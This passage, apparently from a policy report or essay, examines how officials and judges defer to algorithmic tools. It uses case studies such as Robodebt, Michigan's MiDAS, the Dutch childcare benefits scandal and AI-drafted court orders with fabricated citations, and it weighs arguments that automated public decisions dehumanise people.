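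Even so, the judges used the program very little. Two never opened it, one because she could not spare more than ten minutes on a case, and the keenest users consulted it for only about ten cases. Each judge had to produce 80 to 100 decisions a month, and searching took time. A search with enough criteria to describe a couple often found no similar couples. Sometimes the result was useless because a judge must stay within what the two sides have asked for. The judges said they didn't need the program for straightforward cases.

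When the judges found comparable rulings, they were not easily swayed. One judge searched for cases involving a highly paid specialist whose wife had stayed at home. She disagreed with the awards she found, was not convinced by the reasons given for them, and awarded a sum outside their range. She said that departing from other rulings did not trouble her. Another judge had a case in which a father paid more than 3,000 euros a month for an 11-year-old, which already seemed absurd to her. The highest figure she could find was 1,500 euros, for a child with expensive hobbies, and she cut the payment sharply.

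Both judges kept their initial decisions, although the first looks independent and the second looks like a follower. The second admitted that no ruling matched her case, since the father earned far more than anyone in the results, but she still took the results as confirmation. This resembles selective adherence more than the moutonnier effect. Two interviews prove little, but they suggest that judges may use a search of past rulings to support a decision they have already made.

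Time pressure could change that. The judge who cut the maintenance payment said that when she was in a hurry, she felt tempted to look up what others had awarded before thinking about the case. She considered this dangerous and stopped herself, though she still looked.

Hyde and colleagues compare the family judges with a judge who used the same program for injury claims. A man hurt in a street fight wanted 25,000 euros for the damage to his career as a mechanic, but had little proof of that career. The judge was torn between awarding nothing and awarding a small sum. He found and read five or six similar rulings, then adopted the reasoning of an appeal court in Martinique that had awarded 400 or 500 euros on equally thin evidence. He awarded 2,000 euros and insisted that he had borrowed the court's reasoning, not its figure. He may be right, but people are bad at recognizing what has anchored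 them.

Judges can follow a program's figure more easily in injury cases than in family cases. Injury judges work from medical reports, a standard list of types of harm and a customary range of awards, so the program can find closely matching cases. When in doubt, according to Hyde and colleagues, they look for the majority view to keep the case law consistent. Family judges decide what was fair between two people who shared a life, and they can nearly always find a reason why another couple was different. The moutonnier effect is therefore more likely in standardised disputes, where a shared figure also contributes most to equal treatment.

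### Drafts written by language models

Language models give officials finished text instead of a score or a list of cases. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Neals's opinion included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and Wingate's order named people who had no part in the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October, the judges explained that an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

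By the judges' own account, they failed to check a draft that a staff member had prepared, so the cases are not simple examples of a judge deferring to a machine. Judges have long relied on clerks in this way, and it usually works because a clerk who cites a case has normally read it. When the clerk has taken the citation from a chatbot, the judge wrongly assumes that someone has read the case. An official who receives a fraud score can at least see from its label where it came from.

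Lawyers on the losing side found the errors because they had strong reason to check the citations. A person who receives a wrongly reasoned letter from a benefits office rarely has a lawyer to check it. Two withdrawn orders therefore don't show how common such errors are in courts, and similar errors would be much harder to detect in public offices.

Tuite (2026), in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, notes that public employment services are increasingly moving towards language models. Government trials have often measured how much time such tools save more than how carefully staff check the output. In a British trial whose results appeared in 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but that figure does not show whether they saved the time by typing less or by checking less.

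Overrides are also harder to count when the recommendation is a draft. An official may rewrite half of a refusal letter without examining the refusal, or reverse the decision by changing one word. To measure adherence, an office would have to record whether she changed the outcome or the reasons, and compare the facts in the draft with those in the case file.

### When officials follow and when they depart

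The Pennsylvania call workers and the Polish clerks both had information of their own, and the clerks had met the people they were profiling face to face. Having such information therefore does not explain why the call workers departed from their tool more often. The difficulty of overriding the tool does not fully explain the difference either. Call workers needed a supervisor's permission to reject a mandatory label, yet about a third of the cases with one still went uninvestigated. The need for permission may matter less than whether the supervisor usually grants it.

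What happens if the official does nothing fits the pattern better.

| Setting | If the official does nothing more | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| **Polish job centres** | The computer's profile stands | Reportedly changed fewer than 1% |
| **Spanish police** | The calculated risk level stands | Kept about 95% |
| **Pennsylvania hotline** | The call still needs a decision | Investigated 66% of cases with a mandatory label |
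| **French family judges** | The judge decides as before | Seldom consulted the program |

This would explain why a heavy workload led Polish clerks to leave the profile unchanged but led French judges to leave the program closed, since each choice saved time. The explanation also supports Simoncini's point about defaults, at least for systems that produce an answer in every case. But four settings that differ in country, profession and law cannot prove it. The cleanest test would be to require clerks in half of an agency's offices to choose a category themselves before the computer's category could take effect, and then compare overrides and errors with those in the other offices.

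Professional habits probably also matter. French judges regard independence as part of the job, and the American judges who favoured young defendants had a legal tradition to support them. A job-centre clerk whose superiors introduced profiling has neither. The Pennsylvania staff are closer to the clerk in status, but they had spent years deciding without a score, and the county had told them the score was only one factor.

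Overriding a tool is not in itself a sign of careful work. Most of the American bail judges got no better results by doing so, and the French judges who ignored their software kept setting payments by guesswork. The Pennsylvania study is unusual because it could compare overrides of wrong scores with overrides of right ones, and its encouraging result depended heavily on records that staff could search for themselves.

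Simoncini's prediction that a tool captures the decision over the years remains largely untested. Some of the few long-run data come from Virginia, where judges appear to have used the risk scores less as time went on. This is evidence against the idea that capture happens everywhere. But those judges could easily ignore the score, and the prediction may still hold in offices where the computer's answer takes effect unless somebody objects.

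## Did unexamined deference cause the best-known failures in public administration?

Unexamined deference does not fully explain three failures often cited as warnings about officials who trust computers too much: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In the worst phases of Robodebt and MiDAS, no official looked at a case before the accusation went out, so no official could have deferred to the computer. Dutch officials did look at files, but the rules they applied would have ruined many of the same families even without a computer.

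Individual deference is uncritical adherence by a person who could have rejected the recommendation. Institutional deference occurs when an organisation treats a system's output as settled. The organisation may remove the staff who used to check the output, leave the public to disprove it, or keep using the system after complaints and rulings show that it is wrong. Teaching officials to be more sceptical would not have helped a claimant whose file no official opened. An organisation that knows the output is wrong but uses it anyway is not deferring, and this may also have happened in Robodebt.

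### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The scheme divided the person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person appeared to owe money.

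Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims a simplified benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight, minus half of any fortnightly income above 200 dollars. Averaging her earnings over the year gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so it appears that her benefit should have been 600 − 400 = 200 dollars.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit she received | Benefit due on the average | Apparent debt per fortnight |
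|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Working half** | $2,000 | $1,000 | None claimed | – | – |
| **Idle half** | $0 | $1,000 | $600 | $200 | $400 |

Over the 13 idle fortnights, she appears to owe 5,200 dollars, although she received exactly what the law allowed. The tax record and the arithmetic are correct. The mistake is to assume she earned the same amount all year. An expert who reported to the official inquiry explains in Austaxpolicy that this assumption works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. It also fails for people with intermittent work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

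The Robodebt inquiry's report, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described a rigid "system of business rules". Producing the false debts did not require machine learning, since a clerk applying the same rules with a calculator would have reached the same results.

The scheme began as a manual process and later moved online, according to the benefits agency, Services Australia. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention". According to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, the people who received the letters had to check the calculation, which staff had previously done. They had to use a confusing online portal, and the letters left out the helpline number. Some of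 the supposed overpayments dated back to 2010–11, so the payslips that would disprove them could be more than five years old.

The government removed the staff's role on purpose. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. At that pace, checking each debt as before would have taken about fifty times as many staff.

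The robodebt scheme demanded at least A$1.763 billion from around 433,000 people, according to NSW Courts' *Federal Court Labels Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme a "Massive… Stuff-Up"*. The government collected A$751 million of this from 381,000 people, according to Money magazine's *Court approves $1.7 billion settlement for robodebt victims*. The inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

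### What Australian ministers and officials knew

The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. It concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Officials had raised the legal problem before the scheme started. The legal journal LSJ reports that in January and February 2015, the department in charge of benefits policy repeatedly told the department designing the scheme that the law might need to change. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possibility and agreed that work on the proposal should go ahead. The version of the proposal that reached Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the commission found it misleading.

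Cabinet ministers who relied on that proposal were following a paper by their own civil servants, and the officials who wrote it had heard the objection. Neither group was like a clerk who accepts a score just because it is on the screen.

Some recipients got their debts overturned. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. But tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of robodebts (Carney 2023, *The Automated Welfare State*), or little more than 200 if each of the 433,000 people had one debt. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the method in place. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its first rulings on social security and that the agency bring important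 ones to its senior officers, which suggests neither had happened reliably.

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. Carney credits the change to judicial review and class actions, in which many people sue together. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

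According to Money magazine, Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved that settlement in 2021, thought that ministers and senior officials had failed to pay attention. This is close to institutional deference, because people responsible for a system had failed to ask whether it worked. But the Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants reopened the case. They added a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that depends on whether officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The parties settled again, so this claim never went to trial. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) lists both ministerial incompetence and reckless indifference to unlawfulness among the subjects at the head of the judgment, which are quite different explanations.

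His court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. It gives the victims A$475 million, on top of about A$112 million they received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Australian Department of Social Services expected the new payments to start before the end of 2026, according to its *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. TRT World puts the government's total bill for repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about a billion dollars in demands the government cancelled before anyone paid them.

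### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with averages and treated the result as fraud. From late 2013 it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide who qualified for benefits and who had cheated. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and Bridge Michigan reports that its design left out human oversight. Until the agency changed its procedure in 2015, claimants could therefore receive a fraud finding that no official had agreed with.

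Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. Suppose a man earns 1,300 dollars a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Spreading his 7,800 dollars over 13 weeks gives 600 dollars a week, so he appears to have been working during the weeks when he told the agency he had no job. Averaging made the Australian woman appear to owe money, and it makes this man appear to have lied, although the figures contain no information about what he intended.

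Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of these cases found that 93 percent had been wrongly flagged. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of a further 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872 of those reviewed (47.5 percent). The reviews covered different cases, so the lower figure does not mean that the system had improved.

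In 72 percent of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the original finding had rested on averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often did not. Some reversals may therefore involve people who really had worked while claiming benefits. So 47.5 percent is the share of accusations the agency could no longer support, which may be higher than the share that were false. The agency should still have had that support before it accused anyone.

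Local journalists had reported on the false accusations for a year before the state's auditor published a critical report in April 2016, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The auditor said the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, some of whom faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Someone who did not know that an accusation was based on a quarterly average would have no reason to send in weekly payslips.

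In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and left the decisions to trained staff. By August 2017 it was refunding more than 20.8 million dollars, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay a further 20 million dollars to settle a class action, and the agency began work with Deloitte on a 78-million-dollar replacement for MiDAS. In a letter to the state's auditor, the agency's director, Dale (2023), blamed many of its problems on a technology system that an earlier governor had introduced. But the agency's managers had let that system issue fraud findings without a human check.

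### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Machine learning played a part in the Netherlands, where the tax authority also paid childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model was self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked as it processed more cases, without anyone reprogramming it. An official reviewed high-scoring applications by hand but could not see what had raised their scores. An official who knows only that a file is suspicious may take the first irregularity she finds as the explanation.

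However, the law and the authority's policy determined the consequences of an irregularity. From 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the childcare costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It also regarded dual nationality as suspicious and took away families' benefits without giving reasons. A parent who had received 10,000 euros over a year and paid 300 euros too little towards the fees could have to return all 10,000.

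Suppose the model flags 1,000 families, of whom 300 have made a small mistake and 700 have made none. An official who trusts every score demands repayment from all 1,000, while one who checks every file and applies the rules exactly demands it from only 300. Checking the files protects the 700, but by following her instructions the second official still ruins 300 families over trivial errors. Only a different rule, or permission to depart from the existing one, would have saved them.

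The model still mattered because it affected whose papers officials searched. A family with a low score might make the same small mistake and never hear about it. If foreign nationality raises the score, as Amnesty argues it did, the law's harshness falls mainly on families with a migrant background, even when officials handle every flagged file correctly.

Staff at the tax authority's debt-collection centre offer clearer evidence of uncritical adherence, though they followed a ticked box on the file rather than a score. They took the box, marked "1x1", to mean that colleagues had proved fraud, so they refused the family a personal payment plan. But the tick meant only that somebody needed to look further into the case, and many files had it by default before anyone had assessed them. This resembles conformity to colleagues more than deference to a machine, except that the colleagues had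 not yet formed a view. The collectors had also received wrong information about what the box meant, so they are not solely to blame.

In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee found that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the state promised the families at least 30,000 euros each, and puts the number of people wrongly labelled as fraudsters at 10,000 or more. By the time of a second inquiry in 2024, the usual estimate was tens of thousands. Compensation has taken years, and BTW Media cautions that official forecasts of when the programme will finish do not prove that every family has received what it is owed.

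The second inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), begins its specific conclusions with legislation, saying that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending the law laid the basis for much of the misery. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the report also blamed politicians and the press for stirring up alarm about fraud. An official who challenged every doubtful score would still have had to work under that law and amid that alarm.

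### Amsterdam and France

In Amsterdam, caseworkers had real influence over decisions. The city spent several years on Smart Check, a model trained on past cases that used 15 pieces of information to select welfare applications for further investigation. According to the City of Amsterdam, an enforcement employee then checked the model's result. An applicant wrongly flagged by the model faced an investigation, but not an automatic debt.

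The city also examined the system as a whole. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how officials brought in outside experts, chose a model whose reasoning people could follow and corrected it when early tests showed ethnic bias. Officials also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. In a live pilot, the model was still biased and worked no better than the caseworkers. The remaining biases included one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a summary of the reporting on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website.

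A caseworker could not have discovered that bias from her own files, however carefully she read them, because someone has to compare the results for men and women to notice it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 30 applications in each group contain a real problem. The model flags 50 men and 100 women, including all 60 problem cases. Careful caseworkers clear the other 20 men and 70 women, so every final decision is right. But women are still twice as likely as men to be investigated, and innocent women are more than three times as likely as innocent men.

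France's family-benefits fund, Cnaf, has used a model since the 2010s to help its local offices choose which recipients to check. Here too the score selects people for a check and does not itself create a debt. The fund told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. A coalition of campaign groups has challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In its complaint, published by Amnesty International (2024), the coalition argues that the scoring discriminates and breaches the European rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. The second argument depends partly on how much the score determines before an inspector gets involved. The fund's own ethics committee called human intervention and room for manoeuvre a central issue, according to a note from Cnaf (2025).

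The fund replaced the model in January 2026 and published the new version. The dispute concerns the old model, and La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital-rights group leading the case, had to ask for a copy of it. Ten more organisations had joined the case by then, and the group expected a hearing that spring. The fund reported 29.2 million checks in 2025 and 508.8 million euros in detected fraud, up from 449.2 million the year before. Those totals do not show how often inspectors cleared a household that the model had flagged, which would be better evidence of whether inspectors play a real role in the decisions.

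### What careful officials could have prevented

For each system, one can ask what harm would have remained if every official with access to a case had examined it properly.

| | Kind of system | Who checked before the accusation or decision | What careful checking could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt, online phase** | Fixed rules | Nobody in the department | Very little, since staff had no part in the decision |
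| **MiDAS, to August 2015** | Fixed rules | Nobody, for automatic findings | Very little, for the same reason |
| **Dutch childcare benefits** | Machine learning, with strict repayment rules | An official who could not see the reasons for a score | False suspicions, but not ruinous demands over small mistakes |
| **Amsterdam pilot** | Machine learning | A caseworker | Wrong decisions, but not unequal investigations |

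Putting officials back into Robodebt or MiDAS would have helped only if they had also had the power to reject an averaged income figure and the time to ask for payslips. Robodebt relied heavily on averaging and began as a manual process, so human involvement did not guarantee accurate debts. A caseworker instructed to treat the average as proof will confirm a false debt however closely she looks at it.

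The main authorities on Robodebt differ on how much the automation itself contributed. The Royal Commission's report, as quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". Carney instead blames the rush to go digital and the failures of governance, design, ethics and law, not automation as such. He points out that computers had long supported Australian benefits staff and protected them from some of the worst errors as their numbers fell. Both views can be right, because averaging explains why so many debts were false, while removing the staff explains why the government could issue so many. If officials had still had to handle each case, the unlawful rule would have affected far fewer people before the courts stopped it.

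Carney also cites a Swedish student-benefits programme that had to deal with changes in income over the year. Its case officers explained the calculation and let students correct wrong information immediately. The Australian scheme could have done the same with the same tax data. The Swedish officers also spared students from having to work out alone what the state thought they had done, whereas people in Australia and Michigan who could not work it out were left with the debt or the fraud finding.

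These scandals are therefore poor evidence for Simoncini's claim that a tool gradually captures the people who use it. Managers in Australia and Michigan deliberately took people out of the decision, and the Dutch officials worked under rules that would have been harsh in any office. Individual deference probably made the Dutch affair worse, especially at the debt-collection centre, but nobody has measured by how much. To measure this, researchers would have to find files in which the documents contradicted the score and see how officials handled them, as other researchers did with the faulty scores in Pennsylvania.

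Institutional deference fits better, though not equally well in every case. It describes Michigan, where the agency let the system's findings stand for almost two years before it required staff to make the findings themselves. It fits Robodebt after 2016 only if the people in charge still believed the debts were valid. The warnings of early 2015 and the tribunal rulings make that harder to believe, and the promised savings gave them a reason not to ask. Amsterdam's officials had spent years on their model and some were proud of it, yet they dropped it when the pilot disappointed them. Stopping was easier for them because the pilot had left no billion-dollar refund to pay and no budget depended on it.

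Australia's reforms have concentrated on protecting individuals. The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, published rules that outside experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems. It also wanted managers to consult frontline staff on new programmes and respond to what they report. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, expects the reforms to protect individual rights better but to do little about the structural reasons why governments build such schemes.

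## Does AI-assisted decision-making dehumanise public services?

The failures in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands harmed people through false accusations and ruinous demands. Critics of machines in public offices also say that the process dehumanises people, an objection that would remain even if every decision were correct. The word "dehumanise" covers several complaints.

| Complaint | What would confirm it |
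|---|---|
| **The office treats a person as a member of a statistical class** | The result depends on how similar people behaved in the past |
| **Nobody hears her** | She cannot put her side to anyone with the power to act on it |
| **Nobody could show mercy** | Neither the rules nor the software allow an exception |
| **The official stops exercising judgement** | The official signs without examining the case |

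Any of these complaints can be true without the others. A fixed fine from a speed camera involves no statistics about other drivers, but the driver may have nobody to plead with. A probation officer may listen to an offender for an hour and then follow the risk score anyway. All four complaints describe how an office works, so somebody could check them. Whether working that way wrongs people is a moral question that no survey can settle.

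### From the counter to the computer system

Part of the complaint is much older than AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed two large Dutch agencies. Bovens and Zouridis start with the "street-level bureaucrat", Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what those citizens receive. In their account, an agency staffed by such employees can become a screen-level bureaucracy and then a system-level one.

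| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the computer does** | Stores records | Assesses cases | Runs the whole process |
| **Human involvement in individual cases** | Full | Partial | None |
| **Staff discretion** | Ample | Little | None |
| **Key staff** | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |

Student grants went through all of these stages. Officials originally decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew most of their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decision letters. But standard letters required standard categories, which required a standard way of assessing people. Automating one step therefore created pressure to formalise the step before it. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible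 for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

A 1986 law made the change official. Staff now typed in the students' forms, and the computer produced and printed the decision. Students could reach a person only by filing a formal objection. Ten years later, the typists were disappearing too, as students began to enter their own data.

The button-pressing of the early 1980s was rubber-stamping, and it happened without machine learning. It fits Simoncini's account of gradual capture better than the recent benefit scandals do. But the computer was not the only cause, because the scheme was also taking in many more applicants.

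Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After a reform that year, cameras recorded most speeding offences, and a central agency sent out fixed fines without anyone looking at the case. At first the agency did not even print its telephone number on the penalty. Drivers could still appeal to a prosecutor, but few did. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, so even a sympathetic official could not have granted one.

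Bovens and Zouridis think that discretion in a system-level office moves to the designers, who have to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. An administrative court rejected the designers' translation of the rules on students' travel expenses. If a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects everyone in the system, not just one clerk's clients.

The typology covers only offices that process thousands of cases under legal rules, not work such as teaching, nursing and policing. The literature review *Digital discretion* finds that more and more street-level offices are becoming digital ones. It suggests that this change can strengthen a public service's ethical and democratic values while weakening its professional and relational ones. An office could therefore treat people more equally but feel colder to deal with.

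### Judging a person by other people's records

A machine-learning score predicts something about a claimant from what happened with earlier people whose records were similar, which neither Dutch agency needed to do. One participant in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how lay people judge algorithmic decisions, called a woman in one of the cases "a victim of this computer system that has to generalise". When participants compared several styles of explanation, they found decisions less just if the explanation pointed to a similar past case than if it showed how much the person's own details would have had to change for a different outcome.

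Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, states this objection more precisely. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He distinguishes individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination, which a machine might serve quite well.

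Suppose a system flags a woman because three in ten past claimants with the same gap in their income records had hidden earnings. The estimate may be accurate for the group. But she has a letter showing she was in hospital during those months, and the system has no field for it. An official who reads the letter can clear her. The designers could add a field, but the next claimant may have an explanation nobody foresaw.

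Taken literally, though, Binns's standard would rule out much of what careful officials do. The official believes the letter partly because such letters are usually genuine, which is also a generalisation from earlier cases. A more reasonable standard would require the decision-maker to be open to any relevant fact, including one nobody anticipated. A person can meet this standard, unlike a model with fifteen fixed inputs. A language model that reads the whole file might also take the letter into account, so people's advantage may shrink.

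Binns himself warns that individual justice can become unequal if an office applies human judgement unevenly. This could happen in a system like the Dutch grants office's, where only students who objected got a person's attention. For example, 100 students whose parents went to university and 100 whose parents did not might all deserve an exception. If 50 students in the first group object and only 10 in the second, an official who grants every deserving objection will help five times as many students from the first group, even if she is not prejudiced.

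### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka makes an argument from dignity that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. She starts from what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, she argues, that person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for his particular life and tells him of it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. The duty is clearest where a relationship already exists, as between doctor and patient or judge and defendant.

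Susienka thinks that the people who hand over such decisions also lose something. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one defendant after another keeps asking whether the law is right, but may stop asking if the job is only to pass on a machine's answer. Researchers could test this prediction, but she argues for it philosophically and offers no measurements.

An office might answer Susienka by having an official sign every decision. She doubts that this is enough, partly because pressure to conform makes overrides unlikely. But a careful official would also rarely override a reliable tool. Her own account suggests it is better to test whether a person endorses the judgement for this individual and understands its consequences.

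An official who clicks "approve" without opening the file has not endorsed the decision, so she fails the test even if the decision is right. If she reads the file but has no authority to depart from the output, she may feel responsible for the decision, but it is not really hers. She passes only if she has examined the case, could have decided differently and would explain the result to the claimant as her own. The dignity argument therefore requires more than a signature, but it allows officials to use a machine's recommendation. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that no jurisdiction has precisely defined the right that would protect this kind of judgment.

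Personal attention can be disrespectful, which is a difficulty for Susienka. Under the old Dutch grants system, officials who knew their students sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, a generalisation about girls as crude as any that software might make. Susienka also goes too far when she writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A patient choosing between two operations has good reason to ask how many people survived each one.

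Following this argument would harm some claimants if people make more mistakes than machines. Suppose officials wrongly refuse a benefit to 50 people in every 1,000 and a machine would wrongly refuse 30. Keeping the officials would then deprive 20 more people of money they are entitled to. Susienka accepts that a society might reasonably choose the machine in some cases, and wants the public to decide which ones. She insists only that society acknowledge what it gives up. Whether the loss of recognition outweighs 20 wrongful refusals is a moral judgement, which better data could clarify but not settle.

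### What people consider fair

Surveys can at least show whether people think a procedure respects them. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), for instance, participants judged whether hiring or bail decisions treat people with respect and take their dignity into account. These answers record impressions, and a polite but careless official might make a better impression than a blunt but careful one.

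Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked people to rate the fairness of procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. In these procedures, a human decided alone, a human used a machine's assessment as extra information, a human usually just relied on that assessment, or the machine decided alone. Participants did not know the outcome of any particular case. They rated the human with extra information as the fairest and the machine alone as the least fair, partly because they expected the procedures to differ in accuracy.

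But participants seemed to care little whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it. Public opinion may therefore do little to protect dignity, because an office whose staff rarely question the machine may seem about as fair as one whose staff decide everything themselves, even though it is much closer to failing Susienka's test.

An explanation may matter more to people than the presence of a human. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three invented decisions, including one on an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister. Some participants read that an authority had made the decision automatically and others that a human had made it. The decision came with one of five kinds of reasons:

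- no reason at all
- a statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria
- the criteria and how they applied to this person
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another result

Henning and Langenbach found that people generally rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones, in a study with ten groups of 408 to 436 participants each. Reasons about the individual case raised the ratings of both, but raised those of automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap and in some cases effectively closed it.

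The researchers wrote these reasons themselves rather than taking them from a working system. A real system might produce an equally personal explanation that has little to do with how it reached the result, and people might find it just as fair. People can also receive reasons without being heard. The asylum seeker may understand exactly why he cannot move but have had no chance to explain why his sister needs him.

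Who the human is also seems to matter. In an experiment reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, benevolent and honest people thought the decision-maker was. Perceived ability and integrity affected how fair the decision seemed. So how much a person in the loop reassures people depends partly on how competent and honest they think she is.

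Officials may value human discretion more than the public does. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports survey experiments on child protection with 842 top-level Finnish administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Human discretion and transparency about the algorithm both made decisions seem more legitimate, and the effects were larger among the administrators, perhaps because they know better what algorithms miss or because they are defending their profession.

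How people judge algorithms also depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged algorithms and humans as similarly fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling. For hiring and work evaluation, they thought the algorithm less fair, partly because being evaluated by a machine felt dehumanising. The review adds that evidence on how citizens see algorithmic fairness has come almost entirely from Western democracies. Much of it also comes from people reading about decisions that affect strangers. Someone whose own rent depends on the decision may care more about getting the money on time, or may resent the machine far more if it refuses her.

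### What happens to the official's judgement

Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that staff who work with such systems stop asking whether a decision is right and ask only whether they have followed the procedure. They remain free to use their judgement but need it less and less. He draws on Hannah Arendt's account of officials who obey without thinking. His paper is an unrefereed draft that relies on imagined examples, so it shows how staff might come to use their judgement less, but not how often this happens. The field evidence is mixed. The Polish job-centre clerks nearly always went along with their tool, while the Pennsylvania call workers often did not.

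After the 1986 reform of the Dutch grants office, employees complained that they had the equivalent of a conveyor-belt job. Students were also unhappy, and managers came to believe that the focus on processing forms had harmed the service. These complaints were about a badly run office as well as an automated one, because the computer system did not work properly.

Loss of skill is harder to establish. The colonoscopy study is suggestive at most, and it concerns medicine. An office can also lose a skill without any individual losing it, as the grants office did when it replaced the officers who assessed students with people who typed in forms. The new staff had no assessment skills to lose, so testing the same employees every year would have missed the change.

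Partial automation may even be worse than full automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when an expert system (software that applies coded rules) supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the system supported only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level office may be the worst of their three types for the rule of law. If so, keeping an official in front of a screen could make it look as if a human is judging the case, while adding errors that a careful official or a complete system would avoid.

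### When people prefer a machine

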